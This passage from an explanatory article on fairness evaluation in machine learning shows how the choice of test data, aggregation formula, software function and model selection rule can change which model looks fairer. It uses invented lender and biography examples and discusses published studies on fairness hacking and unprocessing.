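These percentages depend on which options the team included. Removing the 10% threshold, for example, could greatly change the threshold's share. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) also warns that standard variance methods are poorly suited to such analyses, because the choices are categorical and some options are available only after others. The multiverse study covers one prediction task and doesn't claim that the same choices would dominate elsewhere.

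### How much of the spread comes from tiny groups?

Stratification probably matters so much in this study because some of the race groups are tiny. It affects which people end up in the training and test data, which should make little difference for large groups. The smallest group makes up about 0.01% of the data, and the two smallest together make up 0.33%. A test set of 30,000 people would contain about three members of the smallest group.

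Rates for such groups often reach 0 or 1 by chance. If a group has $n$ actual positives and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, the chance that the measured true positive rate is exactly 0 or 1 is

$$p^n+(1-p)^n.$$

For $p=0.7$, this is 100% with one person, 58% with two and 37% with three.

The metric picks out these extremes because it compares each of the 36 pairs formed by nine groups on two rates and keeps only the largest of the 72 differences. If one tiny group has a rate of 0 and another has a rate of 1, the model gets the worst possible score no matter how it treats everyone else. Testing on a single county makes the small groups even smaller, while comparing white people with everyone else hides them within a single group. A model could therefore score close to 1 under one evaluation and close to 0 under another, mostly because of a few people.

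The perfect scores also look suspicious, because rates measured on large groups almost never match exactly. A score of exactly 0 suggests that the evaluation covered very few people or only one race group, or that the model gave nearly everyone the same decision.

The team repeated the whole analysis five times with new seeds and found a similar spread and similar importance for each choice. The result therefore didn't come from one unlucky seed, but small groups could still be the cause. With every seed, different types of stratification can put different members of a tiny group into the test data, so stratification could look important every time, even if the type that came out worst changed from seed to seed.

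Small groups probably explain much of the 0.9 spread, but the study does not measure their share. Repeating the analysis without rates based on fewer than, say, 25 actual positives would help estimate it. In a follow-up, *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) combine multiverse analysis with a method for measuring the uncertainty of predictions, and argue that fairness evaluations should include this uncertainty.

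### Choosing the evaluation after seeing the results

Even if much of the spread is chance, an evaluator can exploit it by reporting only the best result. Suppose an unfair model has a 10% chance of scoring below 0.05 under any one evaluation. If an evaluator tries 28 independent evaluations, the chance that at least one gives such a score is $1-0.9^{28}$, or about 95%. The chance would be lower in practice, because real evaluations of one model share many of the same people.

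Simson and colleagues call this fairness hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers adjust an analysis until the result is statistically significant. It can happen without dishonesty, because there are ordinary reasons to test in only one county or to leave out a small group, and an evaluator may stop trying alternatives once the result looks reasonable. Even if a paper describes the chosen evaluation in full, readers still don't know about the other 27.

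One remedy is for the evaluator to write down the target, groups, test population, threshold and metric before seeing any results, ideally in a dated public document. This takes almost no computing time. But the plan may prove unworkable, for example if the test data contain nobody from one of the groups, and then the evaluator has to depart from it and explain why. It is also hard to prove that a choice came before the results when the dataset has been public for decades. And a single planned result does not show whether another reasonable choice would have reversed the conclusion.

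Another remedy is to report results for all plausible choices. This can take a lot of computation, although testing one finished model in several ways requires no retraining. The multiverse team also found that a random 1% of the combinations, about 614 models, was enough to identify the most important choices. Importance scores from these small samples had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full analysis. The importance rankings had a correlation of only 0.529, so the small samples were poor at ordering the minor choices. The team's interactive page, also called *One Model Many Scores*, lets readers explore the results and links to the full dataset.

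Someone has to decide which options are plausible. Including poor options makes a result look more fragile than it is, and leaving out reasonable ones makes it look more solid. The multiverse study includes dropping small race groups as an option, though it strongly discourages the practice. Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, propose involving the public in these choices.

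A range of results can also mix answers to different questions. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies multiverse analysis to social science, reports two types of regression separately because they have different estimands. By the same reasoning, a difference between race groups in Los Angeles should not be in the same range as one in San Francisco, since they describe different populations. Most of the 28 evaluations differ in this way.

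An evaluator can combine the two remedies by fixing the estimand in advance and then reporting the range of results over choices that leave it unchanged, such as how to fill in missing values or which random seed to use for the data split.

### Shared defaults

Researchers can also agree on how to prepare common datasets. FairGround includes a software package that loads, prepares and splits its datasets in a documented way. It treats each version of a dataset as a separate entry with its own name. By default, it fills in missing numbers with the column's median and missing categories with a placeholder, and converts each category into a yes-or-no column. Each dataset comes with a defined target, a list of commonly used features and a note of which outcome is desirable. Researchers who use the defaults can describe all these choices in one sentence.

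Conclusions may not carry over from one dataset to another even when both are prepared in the same way. Simson and colleagues compared mitigation methods on FairGround across 136 combinations of dataset and protected attributes, with five seeds for each. All 5,440 models used the same preparation rules, but the ranking of the methods still varied widely, and no method was consistently the best.

Defaults can also be wrong for a particular purpose. The team describes theirs as transparent starting points that users can change. If a default hides a problem, such as a small group merged into a larger one, every paper that uses it will have the same problem, and readers may mistake the papers' agreement for confirmation. The package also does nothing after the data are split, so evaluators still have to choose and report the decision threshold. Because the collection will keep changing, a paper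 should report the package version and any changed defaults.

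## How were the group results measured and combined into one number?

Suppose the lender's evaluators have settled the groups, data and threshold, and everyone accepts the four true positive rates of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.60. The evaluators could still correctly report the result as 0.0625, 0.074, 0.1125, 0.20, 0.60 or 0.75, depending on how they combined the rates. If they publish only the number, readers have to guess which formula produced it.

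### Two steps from a table to a number

Han and colleagues start with a table that has a row for each class and a column for each group, where $M_{c,g}$ is the base metric for class $c$ and group $g$. Group-wise aggregation first reduces each row to one number, $\beta_c$, and class-wise aggregation then combines $\beta_1, \ldots, \beta_C$ into a single result, $\delta$. The lender's table has only one row, for borrowers who repaid, so it needs only the group-wise step.

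The evaluator must also choose which quantity to enter in the formula. Han and colleagues list three units: the score, which is the group's rate $M_g$; the gap, $|M_g-\bar M|$, where $\bar M$ is the average over groups; and the ratio, $M_g/\bar M$. The lender's unweighted average is 0.7125.

| Group | Score | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.0875 | 1.123 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.0375 | 1.053 |
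| C | 0.70 | 0.0125 | 0.982 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.1125 | 0.842 |

These are the most common ways to combine the results of $G$ groups:

| Aggregation | Formula | Lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_g \lvert M_g-\bar M\rvert$ | 0.0625 |
| Root mean square gap | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_g (M_g-\bar M)^2}$ | 0.074 |
| Variance | $\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_g (M_g-\bar M)^2$ | 0.0073 |
| Maximum gap | $\max_g \lvert M_g-\bar M\rvert$ | 0.1125 |
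| Maximum difference | $\max_g M_g-\min_g M_g$ | 0.20 |
| Minimum score | $\min_g M_g$ | 0.60 |
| Lowest-to-highest ratio | $\min_g M_g/\max_g M_g$ | 0.75 |
| Lowest ratio to the average | $\min_g M_g/\bar M$ | 0.842 |

Lower is fairer for the first five, and higher is fairer for the last three.

The word "ratio" is especially ambiguous. Some authors divide the highest rate by the lowest instead of the lowest by the highest, which gives 1.33 rather than 0.75. A popular rule of thumb requires a ratio of at least 0.8. The lender's model fails if the evaluator divides the lowest group's rate by the highest, but passes if the evaluator divides it by the average.

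Ratios also depend on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. If two groups have true positive rates of 0.95 and 0.90, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is about 0.95. Their false negative rates are 0.05 and 0.10, which give a ratio of 0.5. The difference is 0.05 in both cases. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the seemingly harmless choice between a difference and a ratio can decide whether an evaluator detects possible discrimination.

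### One formula for most of them

Most of these aggregations are cases of the generalized mean. For positive numbers $v_1,\ldots,v_n$ and an exponent $p$, it is

$$\left(\frac{v_1^{\,p}+v_2^{\,p}+\cdots+v_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary mean, and with $p=2$ it is the root mean square. As $p$ grows, the largest values count for more, and $p=+\infty$ gives the maximum. Negative exponents give more weight to small values, and $p=-\infty$ gives the minimum.

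The generalized mean of the lender's gaps is the mean gap when $p=1$, the root mean square gap when $p=2$ and the maximum gap when $p=+\infty$. The generalized mean of the scores is the minimum score when $p=-\infty$. The variance is the square of the root mean square gap, multiplied by $G/(G-1)$. The maximum difference is the generalized mean for $p=+\infty$ minus the generalized mean for $p=-\infty$.

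Evaluators can also choose an exponent in between. Han and colleagues mention a toxic-comment detection competition that used $p=-5$ on the scores. For the lender's model, this gives 0.687, a little below the average of 0.7125 but well above group D's 0.60. So a paper can describe most aggregations exactly by stating the unit, the exponent and any weights.

### A rival model

Now suppose a second team offers the lender a rival model and tests it on the same borrowers.

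| Group | Current model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The rival's average is 0.625 and every group is exactly 0.075 away from it. Which model is fairer depends on the aggregation:

| Aggregation | Current model | Rival model | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0.0625 | 0.075 | Current |
| Root mean square gap | 0.074 | 0.075 | Current |
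| Maximum gap | 0.1125 | 0.075 | Rival |
| Maximum difference | 0.20 | 0.15 | Rival |
| Minimum score | 0.60 | 0.55 | Current |
| Lowest-to-highest ratio | 0.75 | 0.786 | Rival |

The rival model's gaps are all equal, so their generalized mean is 0.075 for every $p$. The current model's generalized mean rises with $p$ and passes 0.075 between $p=2$ and $p=3$, which reverses the ranking of the two models.

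Some evaluators count how many groups fall within a tolerance of the average, but this method also leaves the ranking unsettled because it depends on the tolerance chosen. With a tolerance of 0.05, two of the current model's groups pass and none of the rival's do. At 0.10, three of the current model's groups pass and all four of the rival's do.

The rival model approves a smaller share of good borrowers in every group. It still scores better on three of the six measures because it lowered this share more for the best-treated groups than for group D. Philosophers call this levelling down. Even a model that rejects everyone has a maximum difference of zero between groups.

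### What each choice values

Choosing how to combine group results means taking a position on what matters about fairness. An evaluator who reports the minimum score cares about how the worst-off group fares, not how far ahead the others are. This view goes back to the philosopher John Rawls. *M$^2$FGB* (2025), which trains models to minimize the greatest harm to any group, objects that measuring fairness by the difference between groups assumes that more similar results are always better.

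However, Matos and colleagues advise caution with the minimum score and the maximum difference because one small group with an unusual result can determine either figure, as group D does in the lender's data.

Gaps, differences and ratios measure how equal the results are between groups. They fit cases where unequal treatment is itself the complaint, such as when a law forbids it. But they don't show how well the model performs for each group. Matos and colleagues point out that a drop from 0.90 to 0.80 in a medical model's ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones may have very different consequences from a drop from 0.70 to 0.60. They argue for setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead of pursuing equality regardless of the harm it does.

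Then there is the question of whether groups or people should count equally. The mean gap gives each group the same weight, so each good borrower in group D counts 50 times as much as one in group A. The alternative is to weight groups by size. With weights $w_g$ that add up to 1, the weighted generalized mean is

$$\left(\sum_g w_g v_g^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

(Han and colleagues print an extra factor of $1/n$, probably by mistake, since with four equal weights it would turn a mean gap of 0.0625 into 0.0156.)

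If the evaluator weights both the average and the gaps by the number of good borrowers, the average becomes $1182/1520$, or 0.778, and the mean gap falls from 0.0625 to 0.029. The rival's weighted mean gap is 0.022, so weighting alone reverses the ranking by mean gap. Weighting also gives group D little influence on the result. If the current model rejected all 20 of D's good borrowers, the unweighted mean gap would rise to 0.281, but the weighted one would rise only to 0.040.

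Weighting groups by size makes sense for estimating how far the typical borrower's group is from the average, but it is a poor choice for an evaluation meant to protect small minorities.

### Several classes

When a model chooses among several classes, the class-wise step involves the same kind of decision. Take two invented models that guess a person's profession from a biography, with these true positive rates:

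| Profession | Model P, women | Model P, men | Model Q, women | Model Q, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Surgeon | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Teacher | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Model P has a difference of 0.10 between women and men in every profession, while model Q has differences of 0.02, 0.22 and 0. Q looks fairer by the mean difference (0.08, against 0.10 for P), but P looks fairer by the root mean square (0.10, against 0.128 for Q). With the mean, equal treatment of teachers can make up for unequal treatment of surgeons. The root mean square gives larger differences more weight, so Q scores worse for concentrating its errors on women surgeons. For this reason, Han and colleagues use the root mean square over classes in their own experiments, after adding up unweighted gaps over groups.

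The order of the steps also affects the result. If the evaluator averages over professions first, model P's rate is 0.817 for women and 0.783 for men, and the difference shrinks to 0.033. Women do better than men in two professions and worse in one, so the differences mostly cancel out.

A yes-or-no decision also has two classes, which for the lender are borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted. Equal opportunity compares the groups only among borrowers who repaid. Equalized odds compares them within both classes, which gives two differences, so the evaluator needs a rule for combining them.

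### The same name in different software

Most researchers take that rule from a software package, and the packages differ. Suppose group A has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20, while group C has rates of 0.70 and 0.26. The model approves fewer of C's good borrowers and more of its defaulters. Depending on the function, an evaluator who wants a number for equalized odds could get any of these:

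| Software and function | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn, equalized odds difference, default setting | Larger of the two differences | 0.10 |
| Fairlearn, the same function set to "mean" | Average of the two differences | 0.08 |
| AIF360, average odds difference | Average of the two differences with their signs | −0.02 |
| R package *fairness*, equalized odds | C's true positive rate divided by A's | 0.875 |

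Fairlearn, started by Microsoft, and AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), from IBM, are open-source Python packages. AIF360 also has functions that match both of Fairlearn's results in this example, but they compare only one privileged group with one unprivileged group, while Fairlearn uses the highest and lowest rates among any number of groups.

AIF360's signed average is the most misleading of the four. If group C's false positive rate were 0.30, the two differences would be −0.10 and +0.10, and their average would be 0. The documentation states that 0 indicates equality of odds, but the model would be less accurate for C in both respects. An AIF360 user reported in April 2024 that the metric was wrongly presented as a version of equalized odds. Fairlearn's developers had noticed the same problem when they discussed adding their own average in *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference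 and ratio*. They decided to take absolute values before averaging, and one of them advised reporting the two error rates separately.

The "equalized odds" metric in the R package from Kozodoi and Varga's *Algorithmic Fairness Metrics* ignores false positives, so it is a ratio for equal opportunity. The package's "demographic parity" compares the number of positive decisions in each group, not the rate. If a lender approves half of a group of 1,000 and half of a group of 100, demographic parity holds exactly, but the package's formula divides 50 approvals by 500 and gives 0.1.

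Another R package, yardstick, uses the largest difference between groups in either the true positive rate or the true negative rate, which matches Fairlearn's default. Its documentation, tidymodels' *equalized odds*, also shows users how to build their own version, but the sample code takes the range over both kinds of rate together. If every group had a true positive rate of 0.8 and a true negative rate of 0.9, that code would return 0.1 instead of 0. The page does refer readers to the function that yardstick uses.

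The meaning of "average" also varies. Fairlearn can measure each group's distance from the overall value, which it calculates on everyone together. For the lender, this value is the weighted average of 0.778, so the largest distance is 0.178. The maximum gap formula that uses an unweighted average gives 0.1125.

A paper should print the formula, or at least name the function, its settings and the package version, rather than name only the package.

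### How often does the choice matter?

These examples don't show how often this happens. The best-known attempt to measure disagreement among metrics is in another paper called *Fair Enough*, by Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021). They trained logistic regression models on seven datasets and calculated 26 metrics. They labeled each result "fair" if it fell within AIF360's cut-offs (within 0.1 of zero for differences, between 0.8 and 1.2 for ratios) and "unfair" otherwise. The share of metrics with an "unfair" result ranged from 23% on a dataset of student grades to 77% on a dataset of survival among Titanic passengers.

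Much of this disagreement comes from the cut-offs. On the student data, the difference in false negative rates counts as fair, but the ratio of the same rates counts as unfair. On German Credit, one measure of inequality counts as fair and another as unfair, although the second is calculated from the first and always ranks models in the same order. The German Credit results also list the difference in true positive rates as fair and the difference in false negative rates as unfair. These two differences always have the same size, so one entry must be wrong.

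Majumder and colleagues also found considerable agreement among the metrics. When they retrained the models on different parts of the data, many metrics rose and fell together, and the 26 metrics formed seven clusters. The differences in true positive rates, false positive rates and rates of positive decisions all fell into one cluster. Similarly, *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) applied eight mitigation methods to 32 tasks and found that changes in three common metrics were positively correlated across the 256 results. Some of that correlation follows from the metrics' definitions, because one of the three is an average that includes another. Metrics that are correlated overall can also rank two particular models differently.

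Both studies compared only two groups at a time, so they can't show how much the choice of aggregation matters with many groups. *CIFA* (2026) offers a small real example. It tested two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, on collections of face photographs, with groups defined by context as well as by combinations of attributes. On the FairFace collection, the results were:

| Measure, in percentage points | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
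|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for the worst group | 71.74 | 71.43 |
| Overall accuracy minus worst group's accuracy | 21.04 | 21.61 |
| Standard deviation across groups | 6.09 | 5.78 |

ResNet-50 is fairer on the first two measures and ViT-B/16 on the third, but the models are so close that chance could easily explain the reversal. On another dataset, UTKFace, where they differ more, ViT-B/16 is fairer on all three. This suggests that the aggregation method matters most when models are nearly tied, which is common when researchers compare a new mitigation method with a good older one.

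*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) makes the most dramatic recent claim that fairness metrics disagree, but also the weakest. Alsayed tested software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. The dataset has no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names: A to F, G to L, M to R and S to Z. The paper's new Fairness Disagreement Index measures how far accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates disagree about these groups, by averaging differences in the groups' scaled values and in their ranks. An index of 0 means perfect agreement. Alsayed found values of about 1.0 to 1.1 and concluded that disagreement was substantial.

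The printed rates show the opposite:

| Names | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| G–L | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| M–R | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| S–Z | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The model works best for A–F and worst for S–Z on all three metrics. However, the paper's formula does not adjust for the fact that high accuracy is good while high error rates are bad. It gives an index of 0.91 for these rates unconverted, but 0.02 if accuracy is first converted to an error rate. Most of the reported disagreement could therefore come from mixing the two kinds of scale.

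The evidence suggests that common metrics often move in the same direction, especially with two groups, but choosing a different one can still reverse a close comparison. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens across many groups and realistic sets of models.

### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

Even if two measures rarely disagree about which model is fairer, a team can report only the one that favors its model. In the lender's example, the rival team could report only the maximum difference and the makers of the current model only the mean gap, and each could truthfully claim to have the fairer model.

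In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) describe two forms of this practice. An evaluator can keep one metric and try different protected attributes (intra-metric hacking), or keep the attributes and try different metrics (inter-metric hacking). To illustrate the problem, they simulate 100 people who each have 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes. None of these attributes is related to the model's errors, but if an evaluator tests each one at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 should show a significant difference by chance.

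Statisticians have standard corrections for testing many attributes. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. This protects against false alarms, but the stricter level also makes it easier for a company that wants to look fair to report that it found no significant difference.

No such correction exists for choosing among metrics, because each result may correctly answer a different question. Meding and Hagendorff cite the COMPAS dispute as an example. ProPublica looked at people who did not reoffend and found that black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, looked at people with the same score and found that black and white defendants reoffended at about the same rate. Since the overall rates of recorded reoffending differed between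 the two groups, the system could not satisfy both standards. Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of hacking, but the case shows that a developer can usually find a respectable metric that favors its product.

Authors can reduce the suspicion by including the main metric and aggregation in their advance plan, and by listing every other metric they calculated.

### One standard metric or the full table?

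If everyone combined group results the same way, authors could not pick a favorable method and readers could compare papers quickly. A single number is also practical when there are many models to compare. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, point out that developers may have to choose among hundreds or thousands. Their bar charts show accuracy by age and language for just three invented models, and it is already hard to see which one treats the groups most equally.

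But a universal standard would force one set of values on very different uses. A hospital may care most about the patients its model serves worst, while an employer may have a legal duty to treat groups alike. The AIF360 toolkit includes many metrics because, as *AI Fairness 360* (2018) explains, none is best in every context. Developers would also optimize for whichever metric became standard. If the field settled on the maximum difference, the rival model would count as progress even though it approves fewer good borrowers in every group.

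A maximum difference of 0.20 gives no information about the groups between the highest and the lowest. Publishing the full table of group results avoids this problem and lets readers calculate any aggregate they like, including ones nobody had thought of when the paper came out.

The table has to contain counts as well as rates. Without the number of good borrowers in each group, a reader could calculate the lender's unweighted mean gap but not the weighted one. With four groups and a yes-or-no decision, a complete table has 16 counts. For a model that sorts biographies into 28 professions, the true positive rates for four groups require 224 counts, and the complete confusion matrices require 3,136, which are too many to print but easy to put in a file. Existing software already produces such tables. Fairlearn stores every group's results before it combines them, and Oracle's *Source code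 for guardian_ai.fairness.metrics.model* shows that users of its toolkit can turn off the combining step.

A table alone leaves readers to summarize the results, and when there are many small groups, they may focus on whichever rate looks worst. Lum and colleagues show that common aggregates also tend to exaggerate differences when groups are small. A paper should therefore publish the table and state one main aggregate, with its formula and the reason for choosing it. If there is room for only one, the table is more useful, though even a complete table describes only the model that the authors chose to report.

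## Which model was reported, and how was it chosen?

Most mitigation methods have a setting that controls how much accuracy to give up for fairness. Researchers usually train models at several values of this setting and report one. A paper that compares two methods therefore compares one chosen model from each, and a different choice can change which method looks better.

In this invented example, the lender applies a mitigation method at four strengths and keeps the current model as setting 0. Fairness here is one minus the largest difference in true positive rates between groups, so higher is better in both columns.

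| Setting | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mitigation) | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

Researchers call a plot of such results a performance–fairness trade-off curve. Setting 3 is worse than setting 2 in both respects, so nobody has a reason to use it. The other four form the Pareto frontier, which means switching between them improves one number only by worsening the other. Choosing among them requires judging how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

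Researchers usually have more candidate models than settings, because training passes through the data many times and they can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass. The two biography models that Han and colleagues found hard to rank had the same settings and seed, and differed only in that one came from the fifth pass and the other from the ninth.

Combining methods creates even more candidates. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) presents a toolkit with three methods that change the data, five that change the training and four that change the outputs. A user who applies at most one of each kind has $4\times6\times5=120$ possible combinations. The user also chooses among seven types of model and can set their hyperparameters, the values that control how a model trains. When the team tried the toolkit on stroke prediction, some combinations improved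 both fairness and performance, while others had no effect or made things worse.

### Rules for choosing a model

Han and colleagues found five kinds of model selection rule in earlier papers. Some researchers pick the model with the lowest loss, which is the error that training tries to minimize, and others pick the one with the highest accuracy. Neither rule considers fairness explicitly. Some look at the trade-off curve and choose a point by eye, which other people cannot repeat reliably. Others set a limit on one quantity and optimize the other, for example by taking the fairest model whose accuracy is within five percentage points of the ordinary model's. The remaining rule is to minimize the distance to the optimum, or DTO:

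$$\mathrm{DTO}=\sqrt{(P^*-P)^2+(F^*-F)^2}$$

Here $P$ is the model's performance, usually accuracy, and $F$ is its fairness. The point $(P^*,F^*)$, often called the utopia point, is an ideal target for the model.

For the lender, these rules lead to four different models:

| Rule | Setting chosen |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 0 |
| Highest fairness, accuracy within 5 points of setting 0 | 1 |
| Highest fairness, accuracy within 10 points of setting 0 | 2 |
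| Smallest DTO, with the ideal at (1, 1) | 1 |
| Smallest DTO, with the ideal at the best observed values (0.85, 0.97) | 2 |
| Highest fairness | 4 |

The two DTO rules rank the settings differently because they measure distance from different ideal points. Setting 1 is 0.226 from a perfect score and setting 2 is 0.242. Their distances from the best observed values are 0.130 and 0.099, which puts setting 2 ahead.

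Using the best observed values also makes the choice depend on models that nobody wants. If the lender had never tried setting 4, the best observed fairness would be 0.90. Setting 1 would then be 0.061 from the ideal and setting 2 would be 0.070, so the lender would choose setting 1 instead.

"We selected models by DTO" could describe several different procedures in published papers. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) divides accuracy and fairness by the best results for the dataset before calculating the distance. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) uses an ideal of (1, 1) to choose the training step and the best observed values to choose the hyperparameters. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) uses DTO to decide when to stop training and to compare methods, but selects each method's model using the ordinary model's results.

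DTO also depends on the fairness measure. The lender's current model has a fairness of 0.80 by the largest difference, but 0.9375 by the mean gap. With the mean gap, every model would look close to perfectly fair, so accuracy would largely decide the choice.

A limit on accuracy loss should state whether it is in percentage points or relative to the ordinary model's accuracy. Han and colleagues use "10%" to mean 10 percentage points, so if the ordinary model has 82% accuracy, the minimum is 72%. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) instead requires at least 95% of the ordinary model's accuracy. If that model has 80% accuracy, the minimum is 76%, whereas a limit of five percentage points would allow 75%.

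### Four methods and seven rules

Han and colleagues tested how much the rule matters by comparing four mitigation methods on the biographies with 28 professions and four groups. INLP repeatedly removes information about the protected attributes from the numerical representation of a text. The other three methods are adversarial. They train the main model alongside an adversary, a second model that predicts the person's group, and they train the main model to make that prediction harder. ADV uses one adversary, DADV uses several, and A-ADV also gives the adversary the person's true profession.

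For each method, the team used seven rules to choose models on validation data, which are separate from the training and test data. They then calculated how far the chosen models were from perfect accuracy and fairness on the test data. The distances below are multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and the best result in each row is in bold.

| Rule used to choose the model | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
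|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up at least 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness, accuracy down at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
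| Highest fairness, accuracy down at most 10 points | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Each method is the best under at least one rule, so the inventors of any of the four could truthfully report a win.

The accuracy and fairness figures behind these distances explain some of the reversals. Under the highest-accuracy rule, all four methods have an accuracy of about 81% and a fairness of 59% to 62%. The ordinary model has about 82% and 58%, so INLP ranks first even though none of the methods changes the results much. Under the highest-fairness rule, INLP's accuracy falls to 30% and A-ADV's to 38%, while DADV's is 62%. Requiring five more points of fairness lowers INLP's accuracy from 81% to 54%, because none of the more accurate INLP models met the requirement on the validation data.

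Some of the wins are not robust. In the full results, under four of the seven rules, the method with the best distance on the validation data is not the best on the test data. INLP never comes first on the validation data. ADV wins the last row by only 0.7, and the accuracy of the DADV models in that row had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across runs. But A-ADV drops from first place under the DTO rule to 22 points behind DADV under the highest-fairness rule, a much larger difference than the variation across runs.

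Every method also gets its best score, or ties it, when the team uses DTO both to select the model and to evaluate it. A method can look bad simply because the team selected its model by one criterion and evaluated it by another.

### Comparing whole curves

Han and colleagues propose comparing the area under each method's Pareto frontier to avoid choosing a single model. A larger area means the method offers better combinations of accuracy and fairness. DADV scores 44.5, A-ADV 44.0, ADV 43.6 and INLP 39.8.

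This score, which they describe as unaffected by model selection, removes only the last step, in which researchers pick one point from the frontier. The area still depends on which hyperparameters the researchers tried, because the frontier consists of models they chose to train.

The lender's example shows the effect. Let the area cover every combination of accuracy and fairness that at least one candidate matches or beats. For the five settings, it is

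$$0.70\times0.97+0.08\times0.90+0.06\times0.84+0.01\times0.80=0.809.$$

Without setting 2, setting 3 would join the frontier and the area would be 0.807. Without setting 4, the area would be 0.760. When a method is scored by this area, testing more settings can raise its score but never lower it. DADV leads A-ADV by only 0.5, so testing a few more A-ADV settings might have reversed their order.

Researchers may also have to choose checkpoints before they draw the curve. Han and colleagues took most of their implementations from *fairlib*, a toolkit that Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) built for such comparisons. Its users normally begin by selecting each model's best checkpoint, by DTO or by a limit on accuracy or fairness.

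The full area also gives credit for models nobody would use, such as the INLP model with 30% accuracy, so Han and colleagues also offer a partial area, which counts only models above a chosen level of accuracy or fairness. This is sensible, but authors then have to report and justify the cut-off.

Even so, the whole curve gives readers much more information than one point does, especially if the paper lists the settings behind it. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) lists between 9 and 11 settings for each of several methods that produce a curve, so readers can see that none of them had a much longer search than the others.

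### Tuning budgets and unequal baselines

A new method can also outperform its baselines because its inventors tuned it more carefully. *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (2020) found that tuning ordinary hyperparameters was surprisingly effective at reducing unfairness, even without a mitigation method. When Shen and colleagues reproduced published methods with more systematic tuning, they improved on the original results. A paper that copies previously published results into its comparison table may therefore be comparing a well-tuned new method with poorly tuned old ones.

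*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) is the best-known study of unequal comparisons. It reexamines postprocessing, the 2016 method of setting a separate decision threshold for each group. Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on this method, and the study identifies two common errors in such comparisons.

One error in comparing methods is to give them different underlying models. If a new method starts from a more accurate model, it may look better even if its way of reducing unfairness is no better. The other error is to hold the methods to different standards. Researchers usually make postprocessing equalize the groups' error rates exactly, while other methods only come close, and exact equality generally reduces accuracy more.

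Their solution, which they call unprocessing, is to take a model trained for fairness and choose new group thresholds for accuracy alone. This shows how accurate the model's underlying scores are. Suppose a new method's model has an accuracy of 0.82 and an equalized odds difference of 0.05, while an ordinary model has 0.85 and 0.20. Neither model is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the new model's accuracy only to 0.84, its scores are less accurate than the ordinary model's. The evaluator should then postprocess the ordinary model until its equalized odds difference is also 0.05, and compare its accuracy with the new model's 0.82.

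Cruz and Hardt tested 20 algorithms: four ordinary types of model and 16 pairings of these with mitigation methods. They trained each algorithm with 50 random choices of hyperparameters in each of 11 evaluation settings, or 11,000 models in total. In each setting, they chose the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data, ignoring fairness. They then applied postprocessing to this model at many levels of strictness and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on test data. Postprocessing matched or beat every other method at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

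On three of the five main census tasks, a mitigation method produced the model with the most accurate scores. Cruz and Hardt conclude that these methods helped by finding better scores. One possible reason is computing time, since one method they tested took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was based on. Methods with the same number of trials can therefore use very different amounts of computing, so a paper should report both the number of trials and the amount of computing.

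These results cover only tabular data and methods with usable public code. In theory, postprocessing should do well on such data because it is close to optimal when the underlying scores are close to the best possible, which standard models can often achieve on tables. But postprocessing requires the lender to know each borrower's group when making a decision, which may be impossible or illegal.

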